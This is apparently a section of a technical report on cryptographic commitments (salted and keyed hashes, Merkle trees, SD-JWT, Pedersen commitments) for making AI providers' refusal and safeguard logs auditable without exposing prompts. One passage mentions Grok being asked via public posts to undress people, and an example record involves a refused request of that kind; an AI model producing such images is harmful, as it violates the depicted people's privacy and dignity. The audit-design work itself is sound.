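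Even a very long prompt can be easy to guess. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) extracted 2.3 million different prompts from WildChat, some as long as 700,000 characters. The longest were mainly coding requests, writing tasks with pasted text, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A jailbreak that users copy from one another is easy to look up. Jailbreaks are also among the prompts most likely to appear in a log of refusals.

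Public datasets like these give a guesser a list of real prompts to try, much as data breaches did for email addresses. A computer can hash a list of 2.3 million prompts in seconds. None of these studies measured how many of one provider's prompts also appear in another's logs, so the share a guesser could recover is unknown. It is surely much lower than for email addresses, because many prompts appear only once.

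The studies also counted prompts, not outputs. A long answer is hard to guess because models usually vary their wording, but when a program asks a model to label data, the output may be one of a handful of words.

### The case for plain hashes

The main advantage of a plain hash is that anyone who has the text can check the hash without the provider's help. Many people used public posts to ask Grok to undress someone. If xAI had published a log in Kamimura's format, a victim could have hashed the text of such a post and looked for an entry claiming that Grok had refused. With a salted hash, the victim would also have needed the salt, which a company facing a scandal might be slow to provide or might say it had lost.

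Kamimura's draft format has a rule against storing prompts, but it does not make clear whether the rule applies only to the log or to all the provider's systems. If it applies to all of them, the provider cannot later supply the text behind a prompt hash, so an auditor would depend on users who had kept their own copies.

A user can check a digest only if they can reproduce exactly what the provider hashed. When an agent sends a request to a model, Mih hashes the entire request as the model's server received it, which may include the developer's instructions and earlier messages. That makes the hashed text harder for strangers to guess, but a user with only a screenshot couldn't check the digest.

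Plain hashes also reveal duplicates. An auditor could search a refusal log for prompts that the system refused on one occasion and granted on another, without reading any of them. Burnat uses matching hashes to help detect groups of accounts that pool their queries to extract a customer's documents. In simulations with 30 accounts, the detector found every group of 2, 5, 10 or 20 colluding accounts. The detector also measures how similar queries are in meaning, because hashes alone would have caught only accounts that sent identical queries.

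However, everyone who can read the log can see these matches. Burnat's public ledger lists each account next to the hash of its query, so any reader can see which accounts sent the same query. A reader who guesses the wording of a query can also see which account sent it.

Plain hashes work best for generated images, because strangers cannot guess an image's bytes. Somebody who finds an image online can hash the file and check whether a provider logged it as an output. Kamimura intends the output-hash for this kind of matching, for example with C2PA, a standard for attaching signed information about a file's origin. But the check works only on exact copies, because a website that resizes or compresses the image changes its hash.

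For short text, letting users verify a record conflicts with hiding its contents, because a stranger who guesses the text correctly can run the same check as a user with a screenshot. A provider can meet both goals by giving the user a secret that the stranger lacks. A companion IETF draft to Mih's format, *Selective Disclosure Profile for Agent Action Capsules*, does this with salted hashes of individual fields.

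## Adding secret randomness: salted and keyed hashes

A provider can hide guessable text by hashing it together with a salt, a string of random bytes that strangers do not know. To commit to a value m this way, it publishes C = H(r, m), where r is the salt and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. For the filter level in the example record, the provider takes five steps:

1. It draws a salt r of 128 random bits from a generator built for cryptography.
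2. It joins r and the word "strict" in an agreed format and hashes them to get C.
3. It publishes C.
4. It stores r with the record, where outsiders cannot read it.
5. When an auditor asks about the filter level, it hands over "strict" and r. The auditor hashes them and compares the result with C.

Other kinds of audit already use this construction. In *SOBA* (2011), a method for auditing elections, officials publish salted hashes of ballot identifiers. Auditors can check that each vote record belongs to exactly one ballot, but the public cannot tell which one. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a salted hash as the simplest commitment to use in its framework for auditing AI models.

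### Why guessing no longer works

Someone who suspects that the filter was strict cannot test this by hashing the word "strict" alone, because the digest also depends on r. There are 2<sup>128</sup> possible salts, about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. A guess matches the digest only if both the salt and the filter level are right, so a guesser cannot find the level first and the salt afterward.

Rotem (2023), in *Topics in Cryptography (CS 355) Lecture #3*, proves this for an idealised hash function called a random oracle, which returns an independent random value for every new input. In the hiding game, the adversary chooses two messages and sees a commitment to one of them. Until the adversary queries the oracle with an input that contains the right r, the commitment is a random number with no connection to either message, and the adversary can only toss a coin. With a salt of λ bits and q queries,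 the chance of hitting r is at most q/(2<sup>λ</sup> − q). The adversary's chance of winning is therefore at most

1/2 + q/(2<sup>λ</sup> − q).

This formula does not depend on the message's length, so a salt protects a one-bit setting as well as a long letter. An adversary making a trillion guesses a second for a year against a 128-bit salt would raise its chance of success above one half by about 1 in 10<sup>19</sup>.

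A dishonest provider could also try many salts, looking for two, r and r′, for which H(r, "strict") equals H(r′, "off"). It could then open the same commitment as either value. Its chance of success after q tries is roughly q<sup>2</sup>/2<sup>n</sup> for an n-bit digest, according to Rotem's bound. With SHA-256, the provider would need around 2<sup>128</sup> tries. If it shortened the digest to 128 bits to match the salt, it would need only about 2<sup>64</sup>, which a large company could afford.

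### What the hiding argument assumes

SHA-256 is not a random oracle, and its collision resistance makes a commitment binding without guaranteeing that it is hiding. *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment Schemes from Collision-Free Hashing* (Halevi and Micali, 1996) points out that a hash function can leak part of its input even if nobody can find two inputs with the same digest. For example, attaching the first bit of the message to every digest makes collisions no easier to find, but it lets anyone read that bit. If the message is a single bit, such as the state of an on/off switch, this reveals the whole message.

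Preimage resistance is too weak a requirement for hiding. It means that nobody can recover an input from its digest, and the altered function would satisfy it because the salt remains unknown. Some descriptions of salted hashes still derive hiding from it, including *On Cryptographic Mechanisms for the Selective Disclosure of Verifiable Credentials* (2024). In SD-JWT, its 2025 standard for digital credentials whose holders can show some fields and hide others, the IETF adds that the digest should not let an observer infer even partial information about the hidden content.

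Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, use salted hashes for spot checks of private datasets and assume that salted SHA-256 behaves like a random oracle. Rotem warns that this kind of assumption has no formal justification. Cryptographers have built contrived schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with any real hash function. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, also broke a widely used proof system that is secure with a random oracle, though their attack was not on salted hashes.

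Halevi and Micali designed a commitment that does not need the assumption. To commit to a message m of n bits with a hash function whose digests have k bits, the sender does the following:

1. Draw a random string r of 4k + 2n + 4 bits and compute y = H(r).
2. Draw a random matrix A of zeros and ones, and choose b so that Ar + b = m, with all arithmetic on single bits.
3. Publish y, A and b. To open the commitment later, reveal r.

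To open the commitment to a different message, the sender would need a different r with the same digest y, which is a collision. The scheme hides m because r is more than four times as long as y. An enormous number of values of r are therefore equally likely to a reader who knows y, and the matrix mixes them so evenly that the commitment reveals almost nothing about m. Halevi and Micali prove that the statistical difference between commitments to any two messages is less than 2<sup>−k</sup>, so even a reader with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish them.

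For a long message, the sender hashes it first and commits to the digest, which keeps the commitment to about 9k bits. With SHA-256, where k = 256, this is 288 bytes, nine times the length of a salted hash. Both the IETF and Karamuk et al. chose the shorter salted hash and accepted the stronger assumption.

### Why password salts are different

Many developers know salts from storing passwords, where they are not secret. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, requires websites to store each password's salt with its digest, so a thief who steals the file usually gets both. The salt still prevents the thief from using precomputed tables, such as the one Reardon and colleagues built for phone numbers. The thief must also hash each guess separately for each account's salt, but can still test guesses against any one password.

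If the provider published r next to C, a reader would find the filter level in at most three tries. Public salts would protect the eight-digit user identifier slightly better. Marx and colleagues' experiment with MAC addresses implies a guesser could compute around 400 million hashes a second. At that rate, the guesser could hash all 100 million identifiers in a quarter of a second and look up every user in an unsalted log. With a different public salt for each of a million records, identifying everyone would take nearly three days, but identifying the user in one chosen record would still take a quarter of a second.

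Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Rotem calls the secret part of a commitment "randomness" and uses "salt" for a public string that defeats precomputation. Whited (2026), in *Password Storage*, uses "pepper" for a secret that a website adds to its password hashes and may reuse for many of them. A commitment's salt must be secret, like a pepper, and newly generated for each commitment, like a password salt. A provider's claim to use "salted SHA-256" therefore means little unless the provider also explains where it keeps the salts.

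### One salt per log, per record or per field

If the provider uses one salt for the whole log, equal values have equal digests. Suppose again that 90 per cent of records have the filter level "strict". A reader would see the same digest in nine records out of ten and could guess what it stood for without knowing the salt. The first opening would also expose the rest of the log to guessing, because an auditor who receives the salt to check one filter level can use it to test guesses about every other field.

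A separate salt for each record prevents both problems and is enough if the provider only opens whole records. It fails when the auditor should see only part of a record. An auditor who received the salt along with the filter level could find the user identifier in the same record by trying up to 100 million numbers.

If each field has its own salt, revealing the filter level and its salt doesn't help anyone guess the identifier. The IETF requires separate salts in SD-JWT and recommends at least 128 random bits for each. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026), a draft format for recording what AI agents were allowed to do, also requires one salt per field, of at least 16 bytes and preferably 32.

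The extra salts take little storage or computing time. Six salts of 16 bytes add 96 bytes to a record, or 96 gigabytes to a billion records. Karamuk and colleagues salted and committed to 100,000 items in 200 milliseconds on a laptop.

A provider can avoid storing every salt by deriving them all from one master secret, for example by hashing the secret with the record number and the field's name. Karamuk and colleagues' software derives all the salts in a commitment from one secret. If the derivation is good, an auditor who receives one salt cannot work out the others, but anyone who steals the master secret can compute them all. Farley allows salts to be derived from a separate secret for each person but recommends fresh random salts.

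### Keyed hashes

A keyed hash takes a secret key as well as the data, and the provider can use the same key for many records. The usual choice is HMAC, which Bellare, Canetti and Krawczyk published in 1996. Leichter (2017), in *Why is a short HMAC key zero-padded instead of hashed?*, quotes their definition, which amounts to

HMAC(k, m) = H(k ⊕ opad, H(k ⊕ ipad, m)).

Here k is the key, padded with zeros to the hash function's block length (64 bytes for SHA-256), ⊕ is bitwise exclusive-or, and opad and ipad are fixed constants. HMAC hashes the message with one version of the key (k ⊕ ipad), then hashes the result with the other (k ⊕ opad). The second pass is needed because if a provider applied SHA-256 only once, to the key followed by the message, someone who knew the digest could compute valid digests for certain longer messages without the key.

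If the provider publishes HMAC(k, "strict"), no one without k can test a guess at the value. But equal values still produce equal digests, as with plain hashes, so anyone reading the log can see which records match. If one digest appears in nine records out of ten, readers will suspect that it stands for "strict".

The main weakness of a keyed hash is that the auditor needs the key to check even one record. The auditor can then test guesses against every record the provider protected with that key, and so could anyone who stole it. The provider cannot take the key back. Because the commitments are public, a key that leaks in 2030 would expose guessable fields in records from 2026.

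For passwords, NIST recommends an extra keyed hash, with the key kept in protected hardware, apart from the digests. This suits a website that checks its own passwords, but an outside auditor would have to receive the key or trust the results from the provider's hardware. A provider could instead change the key every day, which would limit the damage if a key were disclosed, but equal values would no longer match across days.

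HMAC binds the provider even though the provider chooses the key, because opening one commitment to two different messages would require a collision in the underlying hash function. Other keyed functions may lack this property, as Facebook's system for reporting abusive encrypted messages shows. *Fast Message Franking* describes how the sender's app commits to each message with HMAC and sends the key to the recipient inside the encryption. If the recipient reports the message, Facebook can use the key to check what the sender wrote. But for attachments, Facebook used a faster encryption method that did not bind the sender to one key. The paper shows that a sender could exploit this to deliver an abusive picture that the recipient could not report.

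Facebook's app uses a new HMAC key for each message, so the key does the job of a salt. A salted hash and a keyed hash differ mainly in how often the provider reuses the secret. For the filter level in the example record, the three forms compare as follows:

| | Plain hash | Salted hash, new salt per field | Keyed hash, one key per log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published value | H("strict") | H(r, "strict") | HMAC(k, "strict") |
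| Tries a stranger needs | At most 3 | About 2<sup>128</sup> | About 2<sup>128</sup> for a 128-bit key, unless frequency gives it away |
| Two records with "strict" | Same digest | Different digests | Same digest |
| What the auditor receives | "strict" | "strict" and r | "strict" and k |
| Other fields the auditor can then test | All | None | All under that key |

### Slow hashes

NIST also requires websites to hash passwords with deliberately slow functions. If a provider used one that takes a second per hash, a reader would need at most three seconds to find the filter level. Trying all 100 million user identifiers would take one processor about three years, but a thousand processors could do it in 28 hours.

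The delay would also slow the provider. Committing to a million records a day, with six fields each, would keep about 70 processors busy around the clock. Adding a secret 128-bit salt takes almost no computation and makes guessing infeasible at any budget.

Slow hashing is useful for passwords because people choose and have to remember them, so they are rarely very random. NIST does not require it for randomly generated recovery codes of at least 112 bits.

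### What goes wrong in practice

A salted commitment can fail even if the hash function is sound, for example when other people know the salt. Farley publishes sample records with fixed salts so that programmers can test their software, and forbids anyone to reuse those salts in a real system.

Salts can also be too short. NIST requires password salts to be at least 32 bits, which is reasonable because they only have to differ between accounts. A 32-bit salt is weak if it has to serve as a secret. With three possible filter levels, there are about 13 billion combinations, which a computer making 400 million hashes a second could try in half a minute.

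Joining the salt and the data carelessly can destroy binding. Suppose a provider puts the salt directly before the data, and the format does not fix the salt's length. The provider could commit to a salt followed by "not blocked" and later claim that "not " was the end of the salt and the data was "blocked". Both versions have the same digest, so the provider can open one commitment in two ways without finding a collision. Neighbouring fields can cause the same problem. A threshold of 0.9 followed by category 41 gives the same string, "0.941", as a threshold of 0.94 followed by category 1.

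Formats prevent this by marking where each part begins and ends. SD-JWT puts the salt, the field's name and its value into a structured list. Karamuk and colleagues use 32-byte salts and write numbers at a fixed width. Farley includes the field's name in the hashed data, so a provider can't pass off a commitment to one field as a commitment to another.

Differences in text encoding can make a record fail verification even if nobody tampered with it. The IETF gives the example of the surname Möbius, which software can write with the letter ö or with a code that stands for it, and with or without spaces around it in the file. These versions represent the same name but have different digests, so an auditor who finds a mismatch cannot tell from the digests whether someone edited the record or a program added a space.

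There are two common remedies. Under SD-JWT, the issuer provides the exact encoded text that it hashed, so nobody has to reconstruct it. Farley instead requires everyone to convert the data to one standard form before hashing. Farley's construction differs from SD-JWT's, although Farley describes the two as "byte-identical". SD-JWT hashes an encoded list, while Farley hashes a set of named values with an extra byte in front, so software written for one format would reject correct openings in the other.

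NIST also recommends converting different Unicode versions of the same character in a password to a single form, which helps people log in from different devices. Doing this to a log of prompts could be harmful, because the provider would be committing to the converted text rather than the exact characters the model received.

A provider can also lose a salt. It could still read the record but could no longer prove that the record matches C, because it would have to search through 2<sup>128</sup> possible salts. Deriving the salts from a master secret makes backups easier, but losing that secret would make every record unverifiable. A provider may also destroy salts deliberately to erase personal data.

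### Who holds the salts

Whoever holds the salts decides who can check the log. If only the provider has them, an auditor can do little with the published commitments without the provider's cooperation. After a scandal, the provider could say it had lost the salts for exactly the records in question, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise.

Karamuk and colleagues remove the advantage of losing salts by counting a selected item as failed if the data's owner doesn't open it. A public random value selects the items. This works if the provider has agreed to the audit or a regulator can impose the rule. A regulator could also name the salts in an order to preserve documents, but a journalist can't impose the rule or issue such an order.

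The provider could instead send each user the salts for their own records, much as Facebook's app sends the key to the recipient of a message. The user's software would have to check the salts against the published commitments immediately, since a dishonest provider could send the wrong ones. The user could then show a court or a reporter what the log contains without asking the provider. If each field had its own salt, the provider could still withhold the salts for sensitive settings, such as a filter's exact threshold.

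But users delete apps and lose phones, and an employer or a controlling partner could pressure them to prove what they had asked a chatbot. The user may also be the wrong person to hold the salts. In the example record, the neighbour has the strongest interest in knowing what the system did, but the person who asked for the picture would hold them.

A third option is for the provider to give the salts to an escrow agent when it publishes the commitments. The agent, an independent organisation, would release them to auditors under agreed conditions, so the provider could not later withhold or lose them. An auditor with the right salt could find the filter level without the provider's help by trying the three possible values. A long prompt has too many possible values to try, so the auditor would still need the text.

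The agent could use the salts in the same way to identify users. To prevent this, the provider could encrypt the salts so that only the auditor can read them, or split each salt between two agents so that neither share is useful alone. But an agent that cannot read the salts cannot tell whether they are genuine. Someone would have to open a random sample of records from time to time, before a dispute arises, to check that the deposited salts work.

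## Merkle trees: opening one field or one record without the rest

A provider that salts and hashes every field separately can open any one of them alone, but it has to publish six digests for a record like the one in the example, or 192 megabytes for a million such records. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, combines all these digests into a single hash, the root. The provider publishes only the root. To open a field or a record later, it also supplies a few hashes from the tree, which form an inclusion proof.

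### A tree over the example record

The provider starts by hashing each field. It then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. For the four main fields of the example record, it computes seven hashes:

| Hash | Computed from |
|---|---|
| A | "Show my neighbour in a bikini" |
| B | "I can't help with that request." |
| C | "strict" |
| D | "0.94" |
| E | A and B |
| F | C and D |
| Root | E and F |

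A to D are the leaves of the tree, and E and F are inner nodes. Suppose an auditor wants to check the filter level:

1. The provider hands over the word "strict" and the hashes D and E.
2. The auditor hashes "strict" to get C.
3. The auditor hashes C and D together to get F.
4. The auditor hashes E and F together and compares the result with the published root.

The auditor never receives the prompt, the output or the score. If the provider claimed that the filter level was "off", the auditor would compute a different C and therefore a different root.

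Doubling the number of leaves adds only one hash to the proof, so proofs stay short even for very large logs:

| Leaves | Hashes in a proof (at most) | Size with SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 64 bytes |
| 1,000 | 10 | 320 bytes |
| 1 million | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 1 billion | 30 | 960 bytes |

A provider can also build a small tree for each record and use the roots of these trees as the leaves of a larger tree for the whole log. Proving the filter level of one record in a log of a million then takes 22 hashes, two from the record's tree and 20 from the log's tree.

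### Telling leaves from inner nodes

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, adds one byte to the data before each hash, 0 for a leaf and 1 for an inner node. The documentation of a Certificate Transparency library on pkg.go.dev (2025) gives the reason as "second preimage resistance", which means that nobody can find a different input with the same hash as a given one.

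Without these prefixes, E in the tree above would be the hash of the 64 bytes formed by joining A and B, but it would also be the leaf hash of a field containing those same 64 bytes. A provider could therefore present the record as having two fields instead of four, with the same root, without breaking the hash function. The false fields would look like random bytes, so an auditor expecting a sentence would notice, but one expecting compressed or encrypted data might not. The prefixes prevent this by making the leaf hash differ from the hash of A and B joined together.

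### What an unsalted tree gives away

The tree above has no salts, so the proof for the filter level also reveals information about the other fields. D is the plain hash of the risk score, and the auditor can find the score by hashing at most 101 values. E covers the prompt and the output together. If the output is a stock refusal, the auditor only has to guess the prompt.

The proof makes guessing easier because it splits the record into parts. Suppose there are three filter levels, 101 scores, ten stock refusals and a list of 2.3 million likely prompts. Someone with only the root must guess all four fields at once, which takes up to about seven billion tries. An auditor with the proof needs up to 101 tries for the score and 23 million for the prompt and output.

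The order of the leaves determines which fields a proof exposes. If the provider sorts the six fields of the example record by name, the time and the user identifier come last and form a pair. Opening the time then gives the auditor the plain hash of an eight-digit identifier, which is easy to reverse. Similarly, in a tree over the whole log, the proof for one person's record usually includes the hash of a neighbouring record, which may belong to somebody else.

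A separate secret salt for each leaf solves the problem, because the auditor who checks the filter level receives the salt for C but not the salt for D. The inner nodes need no salts, since nobody can recompute E without knowing A and B.

### Commitment mode in signed receipts

Farley's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), a draft format for recording which actions an AI agent had permission to take, has an optional "commitment mode" that uses a salted Merkle tree. Revision 03, dated 29 August 2026, is an individual proposal, not an IETF standard.

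Each leaf is a hash of one field's name, salt and value, using the same prefixes as Certificate Transparency. The software sorts the leaves by the bytes of their field names rather than by local alphabetical rules, because two programs that sorted differently would get different roots. The issuer then signs the receipt, which includes the root.

To open a field, the provider sends:

- the field's name, value and salt
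- the leaf's position, counting from zero
- the total number of leaves
- the other hashes needed to reach the root, in order.

The auditor rebuilds the leaf, hashes up to the root, and rejects the opening if the result differs from the root in the signed receipt. The filter level is at position 0 in the six-field record, and its proof has three hashes.

The proof omits whether each hash belongs on the left or the right, because the auditor can work this out from the position and the number of leaves. Farley warns that programmers may get this wrong. Many Merkle tree programs add empty leaves until the total is a power of two, but this format adds none and allows an uneven tree. The time field, at position 4 of 6, needs only two hashes in this format, but a program that fills up the tree would require three and reject a correct proof. The two methods agree on a four-field record, so Farley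 includes a five-field record in the test suite to catch the mistake. Farley added the warning after Michael Msebenzi built an independent verifier and reported errors in the previous revision.

Other parts of a receipt can undo the protection that salts provide. Farley's draft allows a receipt to include a plain SHA-256 hash of a tool's input or output, along with its length and, optionally, its first 256 characters. A provider could therefore salt a value in the tree and publish an unsalted hash of it alongside. The preview would show many short prompts in full, although the draft elsewhere forbids raw prompts in receipts. A provider that wants to hide these texts should leave out both the plain hash and the preview.

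The format deliberately uses a plain hash for safeguard settings. The software hashes each policy file separately, lists the results and hashes the list. If the provider publishes the files, anyone can recompute this hash and see which policy a receipt refers to. Farley calls a digest whose construction is unpublished "an opaque label, not a commitment". A hash that anyone can recompute would remedy the weakness of Kamimura's policy names, but only for providers willing to make their policies public.

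Farley lists software for several popular agent frameworks but does not say which of it supports commitment mode.

### SD-JWT: a signed list instead of a tree

SD-JWT, the IETF's standard for digital credentials, uses a list of digests instead of a tree. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) defines the format and became RFC 9901 on 19 November 2025. The issuer of a credential signs a list of the digests of all the hidden fields. The holder later sends the salt, name and value of each field they want to show. The recipient hashes these together for each field and checks that the digest is in the list. For an AI log, the provider would be the issuer, and the user could be the holder.

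In revision 03 of the receipt format, Farley drops the earlier claim that its leaves match SD-JWT's and recommends SD-JWT to anyone who needs selective disclosure in this kind of credential but not a tree. The SD-JWT specification, by Fett and colleagues, also has a firmer status than the receipt format, as a Proposed Standard that represents IETF consensus.

A list of digests works well for a single record. Six digests take 192 bytes before encoding, and no opening needs a proof. For a million records, the list would be 32 megabytes even with one digest per record, and every auditor would need a copy. With a tree, the auditor needs a 32-byte root and a 640-byte proof.

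SD-JWT also hides more about the structure of a record. The IETF requires issuers to conceal the original order of the fields, for example by shuffling the digests. An issuer can also add decoy digests, which are hashes of random numbers. A recipient cannot distinguish them from the digests of real fields, so it cannot count the real fields. If every record in a log had ten digests, an auditor could not tell which records had six real fields and which had nine.

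Decoys can also hide the length of a list within a record. Suppose a provider logs every safety rule that a prompt triggered. Even if the rules are hidden, a list with five entries suggests a more alarming prompt than a list with none. The provider could pad every list to the same length with decoys, or hide each list as a single field. SD-JWT allows an issuer to hide a list this way and still open individual entries later, but anyone who opens an entry must also open the field that contains the list.

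Auditors have to be careful with such lists, because software that follows the standard leaves out the entries it cannot open. In the IETF's example, a person has German, French and US nationality but does not disclose the French one. The recipient's software returns a list containing only German and US, with no gap to mark the missing entry. An auditor who saw a list of triggered rules produced this way might think it was complete.

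SD-JWT can also tie a disclosure to one recipient. The holder signs a message that names the recipient and includes a one-time value, so that nobody can pass off an old disclosure as new. Farley's draft leaves such a mechanism to a future revision. Even with this mechanism, an auditor using either format could still leak what they had learned, and anyone with the signed digests could check a leaked field using its salt and value.

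### Whole conversations

A chatbot conversation is harder to commit to than a single record because users edit earlier prompts, ask for new answers and continue the same chat on another device. In *VCT*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) propose Verifiable Conversation Transcript, a system that handles these changes. They point out that plaintiffs in US lawsuits against AI companies, including *Raine v. OpenAI*, have submitted complete conversations as evidence, but courts have no cryptographic way to check them.

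The system has three layers:

1. Each prompt and its answer form one entry. The entry's hash covers the prompt, the answer, the model's settings, information about any uploaded files, the time and the hash of the previous entry. This links the entries into a chain. If the user edits a prompt or asks for a new answer, a new branch starts at that point and the old one stays.
2. The last hash of each branch becomes a leaf in a Merkle tree for the conversation.
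3. The roots of all the user's conversations become the leaves of a tree for the account.

The provider and the user's device both sign the account's root after every change. Before signing, the device checks a proof that the new root follows from the previous one. It needs to store only the latest root, its signatures and some key material, not the conversations. The provider cannot rewrite an old answer without the user's signature, and the user cannot invent an answer and attribute it to the provider.

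#### Sharing part of a conversation

A chain works poorly for showing one exchange from the middle of a conversation. Each link covers the full text of an exchange, so a person checking the third exchange against the end of the chain would need the text of every later one. Xing and colleagues avoid this by making a new chain from the exchanges the user wants to share. The user's device first checks that these exchanges belong to the signed account. The provider and the user then sign the end of the new chain.

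The recipient gets only the selected exchanges, the end of the new chain, a time and the two signatures. This reveals less than an ordinary inclusion proof, which would include hashes of neighbouring exchanges and the position in the original conversation. But the recipient gets no proof that the exchanges came from the account, and has to rely on the check by the user's device. If the user and the provider colluded, they could sign an exchange that never took place. The signatures also don't show what the user left out, such as an earlier prompt that would change how the recipient interprets an answer.

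The system opens each exchange as a whole, so a user who wants to prove which model answered must also show the prompt and the answer. The entries have no field for safeguard settings, although a provider could perhaps add them to the model's settings. An auditor who wanted to see only the filter levels across many users would still need a tree over the fields of each record.

#### No salts in the entries

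The published formula for an entry's hash contains no salt. Xing and colleagues list a "nonce", a word that often means a random number used once, among the settings that make the model's output reproducible. They don't require the nonce to be secret, and their prototype leaves it out. Their security goals include integrity, consistency, verifiable sharing and making it impossible to deny a signature, but not hiding the text from people who see the hashes.

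The lack of salts matters less here than in a log that covers many users, because all the hashes in an account come from one person's conversations and the proofs normally go to that person's devices. But the account's root is public, and it hides the text only as well as a plain hash does. The prototype also omits the prefixes for leaves and inner nodes, so it is not compatible with Certificate Transparency software.

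#### Measured costs

Xing and colleagues tested a Python prototype on an Intel i7 computer, without a network or a language model. With 20 conversations and very short texts, adding an exchange took less than 2 milliseconds. With about 21 kilobytes of text per exchange, it took about 9 milliseconds, mainly because the program had to hash more text. Combining changes from several devices took about 58 milliseconds. Users would hardly notice these delays because a model takes much longer to answer.

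The hashes, signatures and related data for the 20 conversations took up 20,896 bytes. This was 0.9 per cent of the text in the test with long exchanges, but 299 per cent in the test with very short ones. The paper describes the long exchanges as more realistic, but each had a 16-kilobyte answer, or roughly 2,700 words. The extra data comes to about 200 bytes per exchange, which would be 10 per cent of an exchange of 2,000 characters and more than three times the text of the example refusal. Adding a 16-byte salt to each exchange would raise the 0.9 per cent to only about 1 per cent.

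The reported proof sizes are also low, because the researchers always measured the last conversation in the tree, which has an unusually short path when the tree is uneven. Proofs for a conversation took 64, 192 and 256 bytes in accounts with 5, 20 and 100 conversations. The prototype writes each hash as 64 characters, so these sizes correspond to one, three and four hashes. In the account with 100 conversations, most of the others would need seven hashes, which is still only 448 bytes.

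### What an opening still reveals

Even with a good salt for every field, an opening reveals something about the rest of the record. In Farley's format, the auditor learns how many fields there are. If a record has a seventh field only when the user uploads an image, the auditor can tell from the count alone that there was an image.

A leaf's position can also reveal whether a record contains other fields. Because Farley sorts the leaves by name, a field called "attachment" would come before "filter_level" and move it from position 0 to position 1. A provider can prevent this by giving every record the same fields and leaving the unused ones empty, since the salts make an empty field look like any other. A fixed list of fields also helps the auditor. Each name has exactly one place in the tree, so a provider cannot include two different filter levels under one root.

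A record's position in the log can also indicate roughly when the interaction took place. If a provider adds records in order of arrival and a day's log has a million of them, the record at position 404,000 probably dates from around 9.40 in the morning, assuming traffic was even throughout the day.

Separate openings of the same record are easy to link because they lead to the same root. Suppose a provider shows one auditor the prompt and the filter level, and another the time and the user identifier. Neither auditor alone can tell who wrote the prompt, but if they share what they were shown, or if someone steals both auditors' files, the matching root links the prompt to the user. SD-JWT has the same problem because the holder presents the same signed list each time, and decoys do not prevent it.

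To prevent this, the provider could make a separate commitment to each record for each auditor, using new salts each time, so that the roots would have no visible connection. But the auditors could then no longer tell whether they had checked the same record, and a dishonest provider could commit to "strict" for one auditor and "off" for another.

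## Pedersen commitments: hiding that does not depend on computing power

Pedersen commitments let a provider show two auditors that their separate commitments contain the same filter level without revealing it, because anyone can do arithmetic on the commitments themselves. Separate salted hashes of the level don't allow this. A Pedersen commitment also hides its contents from a reader with unlimited computing power. But binding depends on a single mathematical problem, the discrete logarithm, which a large quantum computer could solve.

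*Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Pedersen, 1992) introduced the scheme as part of a method for splitting a secret among people who do not trust the person handing out the shares. The scheme is a slight variation on an earlier commitment.

### The construction

All the arithmetic is modulo a large prime p, which means that after each multiplication the provider keeps only the remainder on division by p. The other ingredients are:

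- q, another large prime, which divides p − 1
- g, a number whose powers take exactly q different values before they repeat (these values form a group)
- h, another member of the group, chosen so that nobody knows which power of g it is
- m, the number to commit to, between 0 and q − 1
- r, a random number from the same range, which the provider keeps secret until the opening.

The commitment is

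C = g<sup>m</sup>h<sup>r</sup> mod p.

Everyone knows p, q, g and h. To open C, the provider reveals m and r, and the auditor repeats the calculation.

The exponent x for which g<sup>x</sup> = h is the discrete logarithm of h to base g. Computing h from x is quick, but for a large, well-chosen group, no publicly known method can compute x from h in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

Because m is a number, the provider has to encode each field first. It could write the filter levels "off", "standard" and "strict" as 0, 1 and 2, and the risk score of 0.94 as 94. It could also add a refusal flag to each record, 1 if the system refused and 0 if it did not.

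### Why C fits every value equally well

Since q is prime, h<sup>r</sup> takes each value in the group exactly once as r goes from 0 to q − 1. For any m, multiplying these values by the fixed member g<sup>m</sup> only changes their order, so C is equally likely to be any member of the group, whatever m is.

Every possible m therefore has exactly one r that fits a given C. A reader who could try every r would find one opening for "off", one for "standard" and one for "strict", but could not tell which is real. Cryptographers call this perfect hiding. A hash with a 128-bit salt doesn't provide this, because almost certainly only the true filter level fits the digest, and a reader with enough computing power would find it.

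### Why a second opening reveals the logarithm

Suppose a provider manages to open C both as (m, r) and as (m′, r′), with m and m′ different. Then:

1. Both openings give C, so g<sup>m</sup>h<sup>r</sup> = g<sup>m′</sup>h<sup>r′</sup>.
2. Moving the powers of g to one side gives g<sup>m−m′</sup> = h<sup>r′−r</sup>.
3. The left side is not 1, so r and r′ must differ too. Since q is prime, it is possible to divide by r′ − r modulo q.
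4. The discrete logarithm of h to base g is therefore (m − m′)/(r′ − r) mod q.

Anyone who can open a commitment in two ways can compute the logarithm with two subtractions and a division. Finding a second opening is therefore infeasible if computing the logarithm is infeasible.

### A toy case

In a small example, p = 23, q = 11, g = 4 and h = 9. The provider commits to a refusal, m = 1, and draws r = 5. Modulo 23, 9<sup>5</sup> is 8, so C is 4 × 8 = 32, which reduces to 9.

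But 4<sup>0</sup> × 9<sup>1</sup> is also 9, so the same commitment opens to m = 0 with r = 1. In fact it opens to everything:

| m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r that gives C = 9 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

Each r appears once. Someone who sees only the 9 learns nothing about whether the system refused.

A dishonest provider could also use the table to claim it refused a request that it had logged as granted. Anyone who sees both openings above can compute the logarithm as (1 − 0)/(1 − 5) = 8 mod 11, and 4<sup>8</sup> = 9 mod 23 confirms it. This group has only eleven members, so anyone can also find the logarithm by trying each exponent. In a real group, q has about 256 bits, and the best general method takes about the square root of q, or 2<sup>128</sup>, steps.

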